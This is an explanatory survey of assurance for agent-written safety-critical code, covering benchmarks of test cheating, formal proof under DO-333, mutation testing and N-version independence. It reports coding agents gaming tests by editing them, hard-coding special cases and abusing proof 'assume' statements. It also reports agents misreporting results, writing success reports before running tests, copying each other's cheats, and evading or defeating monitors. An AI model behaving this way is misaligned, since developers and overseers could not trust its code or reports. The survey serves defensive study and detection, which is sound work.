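*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took tasks from two coding benchmarks and altered the tests so that no program could satisfy both the tests and the specification. Some tasks had one expected result changed, and others had an added test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions told agents to follow the specification over the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so every pass violated the instructions.

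When one test expected a wrong result, GPT-5 still passed the tests on 76% of tasks set in real multi-file repositories, but on only 2.9% of tasks that required a single function. Some agents changed the tests, some changed how the program's results were compared, and others wrote special cases for the tested inputs. When agents were allowed several attempts with feedback, the average violation rate on repository tasks with contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%.

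The wording of the instructions made a large difference on short tasks. GPT-5 passed 92% of the short tasks with contradictory tests under the loosest wording and 1% under the strictest. On repository tasks, stricter wording reduced its pass rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent hand the task back to a person worked better and cut GPT-5's pass rate on repository tasks from 54% to 9%, although it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Developers should therefore let an agent finish a task by reporting that a test appears to be wrong.

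*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the short tasks on newer models in November 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), whereas the larger Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and the smaller Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. In all the violations, the code treated particular inputs as special cases. In 16 of the 55 violations in the main study, the agent wrote the special case before it had run any test, so repeated failures did not prompt it.

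Adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions reduced violations on the 60 tasks Ghosh used for this comparison. They fell from 22 to 8 when the sentence mentioned an AI reviewer, to 6 when it mentioned a human reviewer, and to 1 when it prohibited special cases for tests. Sonnet still passed about as many of the unaltered tasks. Each task involved a single function, and the models all came from one developer. Results from ImpossibleBench suggest that instructions may help less in a large repository.

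Ghosh also asked the agents for a final report, and all 55 reports on violations admitted the special case. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cases, though they mostly wrote no explanation at all. Asking for a report takes little effort, but a report that admits no cheating is weak evidence that none occurred. The UK institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most of them would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

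### Differences between models

The security company Gray Swan published a wider comparison in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
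| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a 2026 InternetUA news report on the results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*.

Gray Swan's scenarios cover much more than test results. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up disk space and deleted a file another team was still using. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often a model writes special cases into code, but they do show that no single rate applies to all AI agents. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the rate could change severalfold if a developer's supplier replaces the model.

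Agents that share their work can also pick up shortcuts from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents were told that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing other agents' work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A developer who rejects a special case should therefore also remove it from the repository files and history that other agents can read.

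*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into coding tasks, so a program can identify cheating without a human or a model judging each case. Before relying on an agent, a safety project could similarly put a few wrong tests into practice tasks and count how often the agent reports them.

### Whether the records are genuine

All these arguments, like Holloway and Graydon's, assume that test records are true. That was reasonable when an engineer who falsified a record risked their career. But in 2026, Sonnet changed a test in three of Ghosh's runs and restored it before finishing. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception.

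The simplest protection is to make the test files read-only. Zhong and colleagues found that this worked well against models that mainly edited the tests, such as Opus 4.1, and left legitimate performance largely intact. An agent can still write special cases to pass the tests, so a pass is no better evidence that the code is correct.

Keeping the record where the agent cannot change it also helps. Ghosh's system copied the finished files after the agent had stopped, ran the tests on the copy, and logged every action in a signed record outside the agent's reach. In a scripted demonstration, changing the log on the agent's own machine made a simple checker that relied on it give the wrong result, but the outside log still showed what had happened. When Ghosh gave Sonnet the same opportunity in 40 runs, it never tampered with its log. In five of those runs, before running the tests, it wrote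 a report saying that they passed. It then ran them, found that they failed, and corrected the report.

These records still have to be checked for violations. A language model caught all 55 violations in Ghosh's main study, while fixed rules applied to the log caught 27, but the rules also caught an attempt to reach the network that the model had missed. Zhong and colleagues' model-based monitors caught 86% to 89% of violations on short tasks but only 42% to 65% in repositories, so this kind of review is weakest on large projects, where it is most needed.

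### What hidden tests can restore

In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests reduced violations to nearly zero but also reduced honest success, because the agents lost useful feedback. A developer can avoid this loss by giving the agent one set of tests to work with and keeping another set as evidence for C3. The agent must not write the second set, and another model may also be a poor choice if it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

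A hidden test loses much of its value once the agent learns the result. In most runs of Ma and colleagues' experiment with the data table, the agents fitted their programs to the tests after seeing only which ones failed. If a hidden test fails and the agent repairs the program, the developer needs new tests to show that the repair works for other cases too.

Selecting among many programs causes a similar problem even when no agent sees a result. A program that mishandles 10% of inputs has a 4% chance of passing 30 hidden tests. If a developer asks an agent for 20 programs of this quality and keeps any that pass, there is a 58% chance that at least one will. Human teams rarely wrote 20 versions of a program, but an agent can do it in an afternoon. The records should therefore state how many candidates the developer tried.

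Hidden tests make the original calculation valid again if they are used properly. For the overspeed trip, 30,000 hidden tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, which is the SIL 4 limit for a function that is rarely called on. At a tenth of a second each, the tests would take less than an hour. But they must resemble the demands that will occur in service, including electrical noise, restarts and failing sensors, and somebody has to know how often each happens. Hidden tests also can't reveal a wrong requirement, since they would contain the same mistake.

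### Mutation testing

Before relying on a set of tests, a developer can use mutation testing to check whether the tests would detect a fault. Mutation testing makes small changes to a program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered version, or mutant. If all the tests still pass on a mutant, they cannot detect that change.

The correct overspeed program counts consecutive high samples. The two tests with constant speeds, 3,650 and 3,500 rpm, give full statement and decision coverage of this program, and MC/DC as well. They still miss all three of these mutants:

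| Change to the program | Two constant-speed tests | Add 3,650, 3,650, 3,590, 3,650 | Also add three samples of exactly 3,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at a count of two | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Never resets the count | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Counts 3,600 rpm as high | Missed | Missed | Detected |

Mutation testing is a stricter check on the tests than coverage, and it mostly takes computer time, though a person may have to identify mutants that behave exactly like the original. Like coverage, mutation testing does not check for rules that the agent left out of the code, because mutants only change code that exists.

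Tests can have a very high mutation score even when the program was written only to pass them. If an agent has stored the answer to each test in a table, changing any answer makes the corresponding test fail, so the tests detect nearly every mutant. A high mutation score therefore shows that the tests are sensitive to changes in this program, but not that the program handles any other input correctly.

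Both weaknesses come from starting with the agent's code, so a tester can start from the requirement instead. For each part of the requirement, somebody writes a version of the program that violates only that part, and the tester confirms that at least one test fails on it. For the overspeed trip, one version would react to a single sample, another would never reset, and a third would open the contactor after 60 ms. A coding agent could safely write these faulty versions, since none of them will be installed in the controller.

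## Formal proof in place of trust in the author

Tests support C3, the claim that the code satisfies its requirements, only for the inputs tested, while a formal proof can support it for all inputs. An engineer writes the requirement as a specification in logic, the agent supplies a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and a checking tool accepts or rejects the proof. If the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof, an accepted proof is equally strong evidence whether it came from a careful engineer or from an agent that would have cheated on its tests.

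A sound checker rejects every program that violates its specification, so an agent can't get such a program accepted by making more attempts, as it could with hidden tests. Finding a proof can be difficult or even impossible, but checking a finished one is usually trivial (Brown, Delseny et al., *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, 2010).

How much the developer has to trust depends on the language. In Lean, a language for mathematics and programming, a small core program checks every step of a complete proof. Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and Verus, a similar tool for Rust, use an automatic solver to work out most of the steps from the author's hints. The developer then has to trust the solver and the program that translates code into logic. Either kind of checker is a tool under C1, and it is much easier to qualify than an agent because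 engineers can specify exactly what it should accept.

### A proof for the overspeed trip

This Dafny program decides, from the speed samples so far, whether to open the contactor:

```
method Trip(s: seq<int>) returns (open: bool)
  requires |s| >= 3
  ensures open <==> s[|s|-3] > 3600 && s[|s|-2] > 3600 && s[|s|-1] > 3600
{
  var count := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |s|
    invariant 0 <= count <= i <= |s|
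    invariant forall j :: i - count <= j < i ==> s[j] > 3600
    invariant count < i ==> s[i - count - 1] <= 3600
  {
    if s[i] > 3600 { count := count + 1; } else { count := 0; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  open := count >= 3;
}
```

*s* is the list of samples and |*s*| is its length. The "requires" line is the precondition, which limits the inputs the program must handle. The "ensures" line is the postcondition, which defines the required result. Together they form the specification. Given at least three samples, the contactor must open exactly when the last three are all above 3,600 rpm. The engineer writes the specification and the agent writes the rest.

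The "invariant" lines are hints for the proof. They describe what is true each time the program reaches the top of the loop: the latest *count* samples were all high, and the sample before them, if there was one, was not. Dafny then has three main things to prove:

1. The invariants hold before the loop starts. Both counters are zero, so there are no samples to check.
2. If the invariants hold before a pass through the loop, they still hold after it. A high sample makes the run one longer, and any other sample ends the run and resets the count.
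3. When the loop ends, the invariants imply the postcondition. A count of three or more means that the last three samples were high, and a smaller count means that at least one of them was not.

This reasoning works for a list of any length, so it covers the sequences that nobody has time to test. It also rules out the three mutants that the constant-speed tests missed. Without the reset, step 2 fails at the first low sample. If the program counts 3,600 rpm as high, step 2 fails for a sample of exactly 3,600. If the contactor opens at a count of two, step 3 fails. Nobody needs to review the agent's hints separately, because a false invariant makes the proof fail.

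### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use proofs as certification evidence. It covers theorem proving, as in the example above, and two other techniques. Model checking explores every state a model of the software can reach, and abstract interpretation calculates safe limits on the values variables can take.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A400M, A380 and A350 aircraft. An engineer writes each low-level requirement as preconditions and postconditions, writes a C function to implement it, and gives both to a proof tool. This took less effort overall than unit testing, partly because it made maintenance easier. Dassault-Aviation used proof on flight control code that a generator had produced from diagrams, in units of about 50,000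 lines. Its engineers wanted to show that a few hundred internal assumptions would still hold under abnormal inputs, which they had judged too costly to test. One analyser proved about 85% of the assumptions, and another proved the rest.

Structural coverage has no meaning for a proof, because nothing runs. DO-333 replaces it with four activities:

- Show that every requirement has a proof and that every assumption behind the proof is justified.
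- Show that the requirements specify an output for every input. For the trip, this would expose the missing rule for invalid samples, provided that the formal model includes invalid samples.
- Show that each output depends only on the intended inputs. The check would fail if the contactor command also depended on a temperature reading.
- Look for code that corresponds to no requirement. DO-333 asks for a review or a non-formal analysis here.

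The fourth activity, which a proof doesn't cover, probably needs more care for agents' code than for a person's, because agents tend to add things.

According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), a developer who uses proof must still show the same things about the executable code, but shows in a different way that the verification was sufficient. A proof about source code counts as evidence about the executable only if the compiler preserved the proven properties, so Airbus also analyses the compiler's output. Airbus's high-level requirements are informal, and engineers test the integrated software against them, including the software's timing and its interaction with the hardware.

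Brown and colleagues, who helped to draft the supplement, expected testing of the executable to remain mandatory. HCSS's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) adds that if any testing is used to show that the executable complies with its requirements, conventional structural coverage is required again. Under that rule, a project that mixes tests and proofs would save less than its developers might hope. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* gives worked examples of all three techniques applied to a flight guidance system.

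### Safety cases derived from proofs

Researchers connected with NASA faced a similar problem before coding agents existed. A commercial generator had produced the code for part of a spacecraft's guidance system from engineers' diagrams, and nobody had qualified the generator. Basir, Denney and Fischer described a solution in *Building Heterogeneous Safety Cases for Automatically Generated Code* (2011). Their tool, AutoCert, verified each generated program instead of the generator, and they used the resulting proofs to build a safety case automatically.

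An engineer first lists the assumptions about the program's inputs and the requirements on its outputs. AutoCert adds the hints the proof needs and sends the remaining proof obligations to a theorem prover. Other software then draws the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, starting from the claim that the software satisfies all its requirements and ending with individual proofs.

One requirement was to convert navigation data into a coordinate system centred on the Earth. The safety case supports it with three claims:

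- The formula correctly expresses the requirement.
- The variable in the code represents the right signal in the diagram.
- The code satisfies the formula.

The theorem prover establishes only the last of these. The formula needs supporting documentation, and a reviewer has to check the variable's name. Basir and colleagues note that the software could refuse to build a safety case if evidence for the formula were missing. The same rule would be sensible for agent-written code.

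The safety case also lists its own limits. The proofs apply only to the source code, do not show that the program finishes, ignore timing, and treat decimal arithmetic as exact. The argument also assumes that the engineer's assumptions do not contradict one another, since anything can be proved from a contradiction. *Safety Cases for the Formal Verification of Automatically Generated Code*, a doctoral thesis (Basir, 2010), had exposing such assumptions as a main aim. It calls the result a "structured reading guide" to the software and its proofs.

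AutoCert found its hints by recognising patterns in the generator's repetitive code. An agent's code is less predictable, but the agent can write the hints itself, so the approach may work at least as well for agents.

### How often models can supply a proof

All this is useful only if agents can produce proofs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on writing both code and proof from a formal specification, which it calls vericoding. The results date from September 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Most tasks involved a single function, and the models usually had five attempts.

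Writing a proof for existing code is easier, and models have since become very good at it. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could prove 76% of 150 small Verus programs, but only 54% of tasks from real Rust systems, whose files were about 30 times as long. By October, Claude Opus 5 had proved 99.3% of the same small programs, according to *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026). Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro also solved all 40 of that paper's longer tasks. These concerned how systems behave over time, such as whether a request eventually gets a reply, but the proofs were about models of the systems, not running code.

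When an agent has to write the program as well, success depends much more on how hard the problem is. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) translated 250 competition problems into Dafny specifications. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of them in a single attempt. The AxDafny system, which returns the verifier's error messages to the model for up to 20 attempts, solved 56.4% overall, including 75% of easy problems, 52% of medium ones and 28% of hard ones. Newer models would presumably do better.

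A low success rate adds work but doesn't make an accepted proof less trustworthy. If an agent fails on 72 of 100 functions, the developer knows which 72 to verify in some other way. A developer who relies on test results may not know which functions are faulty.

### Proofs about truck software

*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on two software modules from Scania trucks. One blocks the gearbox when the engine is in danger of overspeeding, and the other warns the driver when the steering fluid is low. The researchers wrote a contract for each main function, with preconditions and postconditions in comments that a proof tool can read. The tool proved all 86 obligations for the engineers' gearbox module and all 80 for their steering-fluid module.

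The researchers then asked language models to write both modules. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gearbox module passed the proof and every other check, including one against the MISRA-C coding rules, which the engineers' version had failed. The researchers attribute that failure to Scania's adaptations of the rules. GPT-4o's gearbox module passed the proof but broke the coding rules. Every model-written steering-fluid module that the researchers report exceeded the proof tool's ten-minute limit. Length alone cannot explain the timeouts, since Sonnet's versions had about twice as many lines as the engineers' but GPT-4o's was slightly shorter. A timeout does not show whether the code is correct, so a developer would have to rely on testing or ask for another version.

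A function can satisfy its contract and still call some unrelated part of the truck's software, if the effects of the call lie outside the properties in the contract. Amilon and colleagues therefore added an interface contract that lists the functions each module may call, and a tool that checks it. This supports the part of C2 about code that does nothing extra.

Specifying and verifying each module took about two person-weeks. The steering-fluid module has 88 lines of C and 271 lines of contracts. Its written requirements were poor, and the researchers resolved some ambiguities by looking at the engineers' code. The proof is therefore weaker evidence about the engineers' version, because the contracts may repeat choices the engineers made.

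Suppliers are starting to sell coding agents together with formal proof. In November 2026, AdaCore announced GNAT Foundry, which pairs AI code generation with proof in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* states that the product "proves every line". A buyer should ask what it proves about each line, since showing that a line cannot crash does not show that it meets its requirement. Military Embedded Systems reports that a detailed process exists for using SPARK in place of some tests under DO-333, and that this process has been discussed with the FAA and EASA.

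### Specifications that demand too little

Suppose the engineer had written the postcondition of *Trip* as "if the contactor opens, the last three samples were high". A program that never opens the contactor satisfies this, and a sound checker would accept it.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions about a verified program: whether the verifier accepted it, whether the proof is tied to a specification, and whether that specification captures what the user wanted.

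To compare the first two, they used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating verified code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification. The remaining 3.4% had a postcondition that didn't refer to a separate specification, though it might still be good. The method's example prompt had expressed the expected results as run-time checks, which Dafny assumes will succeed when it verifies a program. So for most of the programs, Dafny had proved little more than that they were well formed and would finish.

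Vempaty and colleagues then examined their own system, which uses an agent to write specifications and rejects any proof that does not refer to one. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.48%) still failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) on another. Specifications that missed part of the requirement are an obvious explanation, though faults in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also have contributed. Passing the tests did not show that a specification was adequate either. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the tests on the second benchmark, only 535 passed further checks, including whether the postcondition accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

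Mistakes in the model of a system can make a proof empty too. Strelbytska and colleagues asked an agent to prove that a published design for coordinating several computers never has two leaders in the same election term. The agent first offered a ten-step counterexample, but a second agent found that its first step was impossible. The original agent then proved the property, which held only because a mistake in the design prevented any computer in a group of two or more from ever becoming a candidate.

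Faulty versions of the trip, written from the requirement, can reveal weaknesses in the specification as well as in the tests. A developer runs each version and evaluates the postcondition on its outputs. If the postcondition holds for every output of the never-opening version, it is too weak. The developer should also confirm that at least one realistic input satisfies the precondition, because any program trivially satisfies a specification whose precondition is impossible.

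### Facts that the agent assumes

Proof languages also let an author state a fact without proving it. Dafny and Verus both have an "assume" statement, and Lean has a placeholder called "sorry". Engineers need these for facts about hardware and libraries that lie outside the verified code. An agent can misuse them by assuming something false. It can then prove anything, and Verus will still report no errors.

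This kind of cheating is easier to detect than a special case written for a test, because each language has a limited number of ways to skip a proof. Breen and colleagues reject files that contain any known way to do so. They also check that every original precondition and postcondition is still present. An agent could still add a precondition that no input can satisfy, so they require the supplied specification to stay unmodified. A language model also reviews each file for other tricks.

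Strelbytska and colleagues look for any new statement of this kind that was not in the original task, including ones that an agent has hidden behind a different name. To compare models, they used a simpler safeguard. Each model returned only the body of the proof, and a program inserted it into the original file, so the model could not change the problem. In their main system, the agent that writes proofs cannot approve them. A separate program running under another user account does that and records every verdict in a signed log.

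Some assumptions will remain for good reasons. The overspeed controller needs the assumption that its driver returns the true shaft speed. A person should approve each assumption, and the assurance case should include it with its own evidence, such as a calibration record for the sensor.

### Timing, compiler and hardware

*Trip* satisfies its specification but would fail in service. It rereads the entire list for every new sample, and after an hour at one sample every 10 ms, the list has 360,000 entries. The program would eventually miss its 50 ms limit. A version that keeps the count between samples avoids this, but the specification gives an agent no reason to prefer it.

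Breen and colleagues saw the same problem when they ran verified programs against the original competition tests. Only 32 of the 75 verified solutions to easy problems passed, and only 6 of the 52 solutions to medium problems. The rest took too long or used too much memory, but none gave a wrong answer. Translating the programs from Dafny into Python caused part of the slowness. The researchers had reviewed and corrected the specifications beforehand, which may be why these programs gave no wrong answers while some of Vempaty and colleagues' programs failed hidden tests.

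Some timing questions also have a mathematical answer. Airbus uses analysis tools on the executable program to calculate its longest possible running time and its maximum stack use. The tools need an accurate description of the processor, and engineers still test timing on the real computer.

Numbers can also behave differently in the proof and on the machine. Dafny's integers have no upper limit. If somebody rewrote the trip in C with an eight-bit counter, the count would return to zero after 256 high samples in a row, or about 2.6 seconds, and the command to open would disappear for 30 ms. Verification tools for C can check for such overflows, but a proof about the Dafny version would not apply to the C version. No proof about software can show that the contactor's metal contacts have not welded together.

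### What a proof passes back to C2

For the overspeed trip, C3 now splits into parts that need different evidence:

| Part of C3 | Evidence | Does it depend on who wrote the code? |
|---|---|---|
| The source code gives the command to open after exactly the right sequences | A checked proof with no unapproved assumptions | No |
| The compiled program behaves like the source code | Analysis of the compiler's output, and tests on the controller | Very little |
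| The command comes early enough for the contactor to open within 50 ms | Analysis of the longest running time, and timing tests | A little, because tests cannot exercise every path |
| The contactor opens when commanded | Tests of the hardware | No |

A proof settles the part of C3 that depended most on the author's good faith. The testers no longer have to assume that the program treats 3,700 rpm and 3,701 rpm alike.

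But the proof assumes the specification is correct, so any mistake in the specification becomes a problem for C2. Somebody still has to decide what happens after an invalid sample and when the 50 ms begin. According to Brown and colleagues, a review or analysis must show that the formal statement faithfully represents the informal requirement, and only a review can show that a derived requirement is correct and has a reason to exist.

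If the agent writes the specification as well as the code, C2 depends on trust in the agent, even though the proof removed that trust from C3. Engineers can avoid this by writing the specification themselves, or by reviewing it line by line before the agent starts on the code. Reviewing the two lines of *Trip* is quick, but for Scania's steering-fluid module it would mean reading three times as many lines of contracts as of code.

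## Independent checking when checkers may share mistakes

Claim C4 in the overspeed example is that the reviewers and testers did not repeat the author's mistakes. Human teams support this claim by showing that different people wrote and checked the code. Two sessions of one language model share no memory of the job but had the same training, so it is unclear whether they count as independent.

### What the standards mean by independence

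Under DO-178C, verification is independent if someone other than the item's developer does it, or if a tool does an equivalent job. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from the test-tool maker LDRA, says the purpose is to keep one misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. The checker can work for the same company and report to the same manager as the developer.

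DO-178C requires independence for 18 of its 69 objectives at Level B and for 30 of 71 at Level A:

| Item | Independent checks at Level B | Further independent checks at Level A |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Compliance with the level above, accuracy and consistency, algorithms | None |
| Architecture | None | Compatibility with the requirements, consistency, partitioning |
| Source code and configuration data | Code complies with low-level requirements; configuration data is correct and verified | Code complies with the architecture and is accurate and consistent |
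| Object code | Compliance with low-level requirements | Robustness against abnormal inputs to low-level requirements |
| The tests themselves | Statement and decision coverage, coverage of the links between components | Test procedures and results, coverage of requirements, MC/DC, object code that does not trace to the source |
| Quality assurance | All five objectives | None |

According to LDRA, programmers must not write the tests based on low-level requirements for their own code, but they may write those based on high-level requirements, because developing high-level requirements is generally more collaborative. That reason doesn't hold for an agent that simply receives the finished requirements, though the permission still applies. The agent could measure the 50 ms from the wrong moment in both the program and the high-level tests, and a Level B developer would still have met the independence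 rules for those tests.

IEC 61508 requires only an independent person to carry out the functional safety assessment at SIL 1, but a separate organisation at SIL 4. At SIL 2 and 3, the developer chooses between a stricter and a looser arrangement, and a complex or novel design calls for the stricter one. Code from an agent would presumably count as novel.

IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems and software, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the checkers form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means they decide for themselves what to examine. Financial independence means the developers do not control the checkers' budget. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts these to agents. In its version, the checking model must not have access to the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. The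 software that runs the builder must not be able to start, configure or stop the checker, and nobody should reward the checker for the builder's success.

An auditor can confirm all these arrangements from documents, but determining whether two checkers miss different faults takes statistical measurement, which none of the three standards requires.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses 10% of the faults that got past the first, so 1% of all faults escape both. If the misses are correlated, the share that escapes both is

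*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is each checker's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the checkers miss exactly the same faults. With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, 55 escape both checkers instead of 10.

A weaker second checker can be more useful than a stronger one if its mistakes are independent of the first checker's. For example, if the first misses 10% of faults and the second independently misses 30%, both miss only 3%.

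Checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers never communicate. Suppose 90% of faults are easy to find and 10% are hard, and each of two checkers misses 3% of the easy ones and 73% of the hard ones. Each misses 10% overall. If neither influences the other, both miss the same 5.4% of faults, nearly all of them hard, compared with 1% if their misses were uncorrelated. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, trace this explanation to a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee of programs that fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to teams that work in different ways. Such teams may find different inputs difficult, in which case their programs could fail together even less often than if their failures were independent.

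### The Knight and Leveson experiment

N-version programming relies on independence in the same way. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them produce. Airbus used two versions for the A310's slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of the idea. The researchers asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 versions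 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, while their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such tests if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once in two of the tests.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Two programs with this fault failed 231 and 37 times because their algorithms differed, but the first failed every time the second did. Working at different universities and having more experience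 gave little protection. The common faults in the early analysis all appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other students.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's development process had been too casual and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independence. Voting fails when programs go wrong on the same input, even if their faults are different. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the versions little room to differ.

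The critics were probably right that the development process matters. Almeida and colleagues cite a later experiment in which better training and stable specifications greatly reduced coincident failures. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. One of the critics had taken part in that study.

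In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting still reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for three, but the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the reliability that life-critical software needs. DO-178C lists the verification of multiple dissimilar versions among its alternative methods, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), so a developer has to justify any credit for them.

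### The same question with agents

N-version programming was rare because it was expensive, but language models have made extra versions cheap, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. Three 2026 studies examine whether those versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with its original specification. They used five agent systems with 23 models, and each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million tests that followed. Two or more programs failed together in 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

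Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent did not reliably prevent the mistake. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. For pairs from different agent systems, the figure was 87 of 158.

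Majority voting among three programs reduced the average from 387 failures per million tests to 131. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for N-version programming, but the results were very uneven. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. The other 5,452 groups failed about 416 times each, more than the average single program. Voting removed mistakes that only one member of a group had made, but it was almost useless when two members had made the geometric mistake.

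In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed a few basic tests, they found that failures were significantly correlated in 66% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 72% on edge cases.

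A single program had an 88% chance of passing every test for its problem. Voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five, which is less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. The table shows the share of that possible improvement that voting achieved:

| Programs in the vote | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
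| All in one language | 37% | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 44% | 44% |

Changing the prompt made hardly any difference. No combination beat the best single model; the strongest pair reached 97%, and GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. Programs that failed on different inputs often shared an underlying fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, most of which came from the same mistaken shortcut. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the success rates don't apply to current agents, though the correlations may.

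Almeida and colleagues studied pairs of programs, where a pair fails only if both programs fail. The overspeed trip could work this way if each of two controllers could open the contactor by itself, though this would cause more unnecessary trips. The researchers collected old human-written programs for three small mathematical problems and had 14 models write up to 24,800 more for each problem.

Pairs of one human-written and one model-written program usually did best. On a problem about factorials, when single programs failed about once in 100,000 tests, these mixed pairs failed 407 times less often than single programs, compared with 212 times for pairs of human-written programs and 119 times for pairs of model-written ones. On another problem, some mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent.

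Some of the larger ratios are misleading. In one case, pairing people with weaker models improved reliability by a factor of more than 2.9 million, but Almeida and colleagues point out that almost all the reliability came from the human program. The human programs were also written before AI assistants. Programmers who now work with the same models every day may make more of the mistakes those models make.

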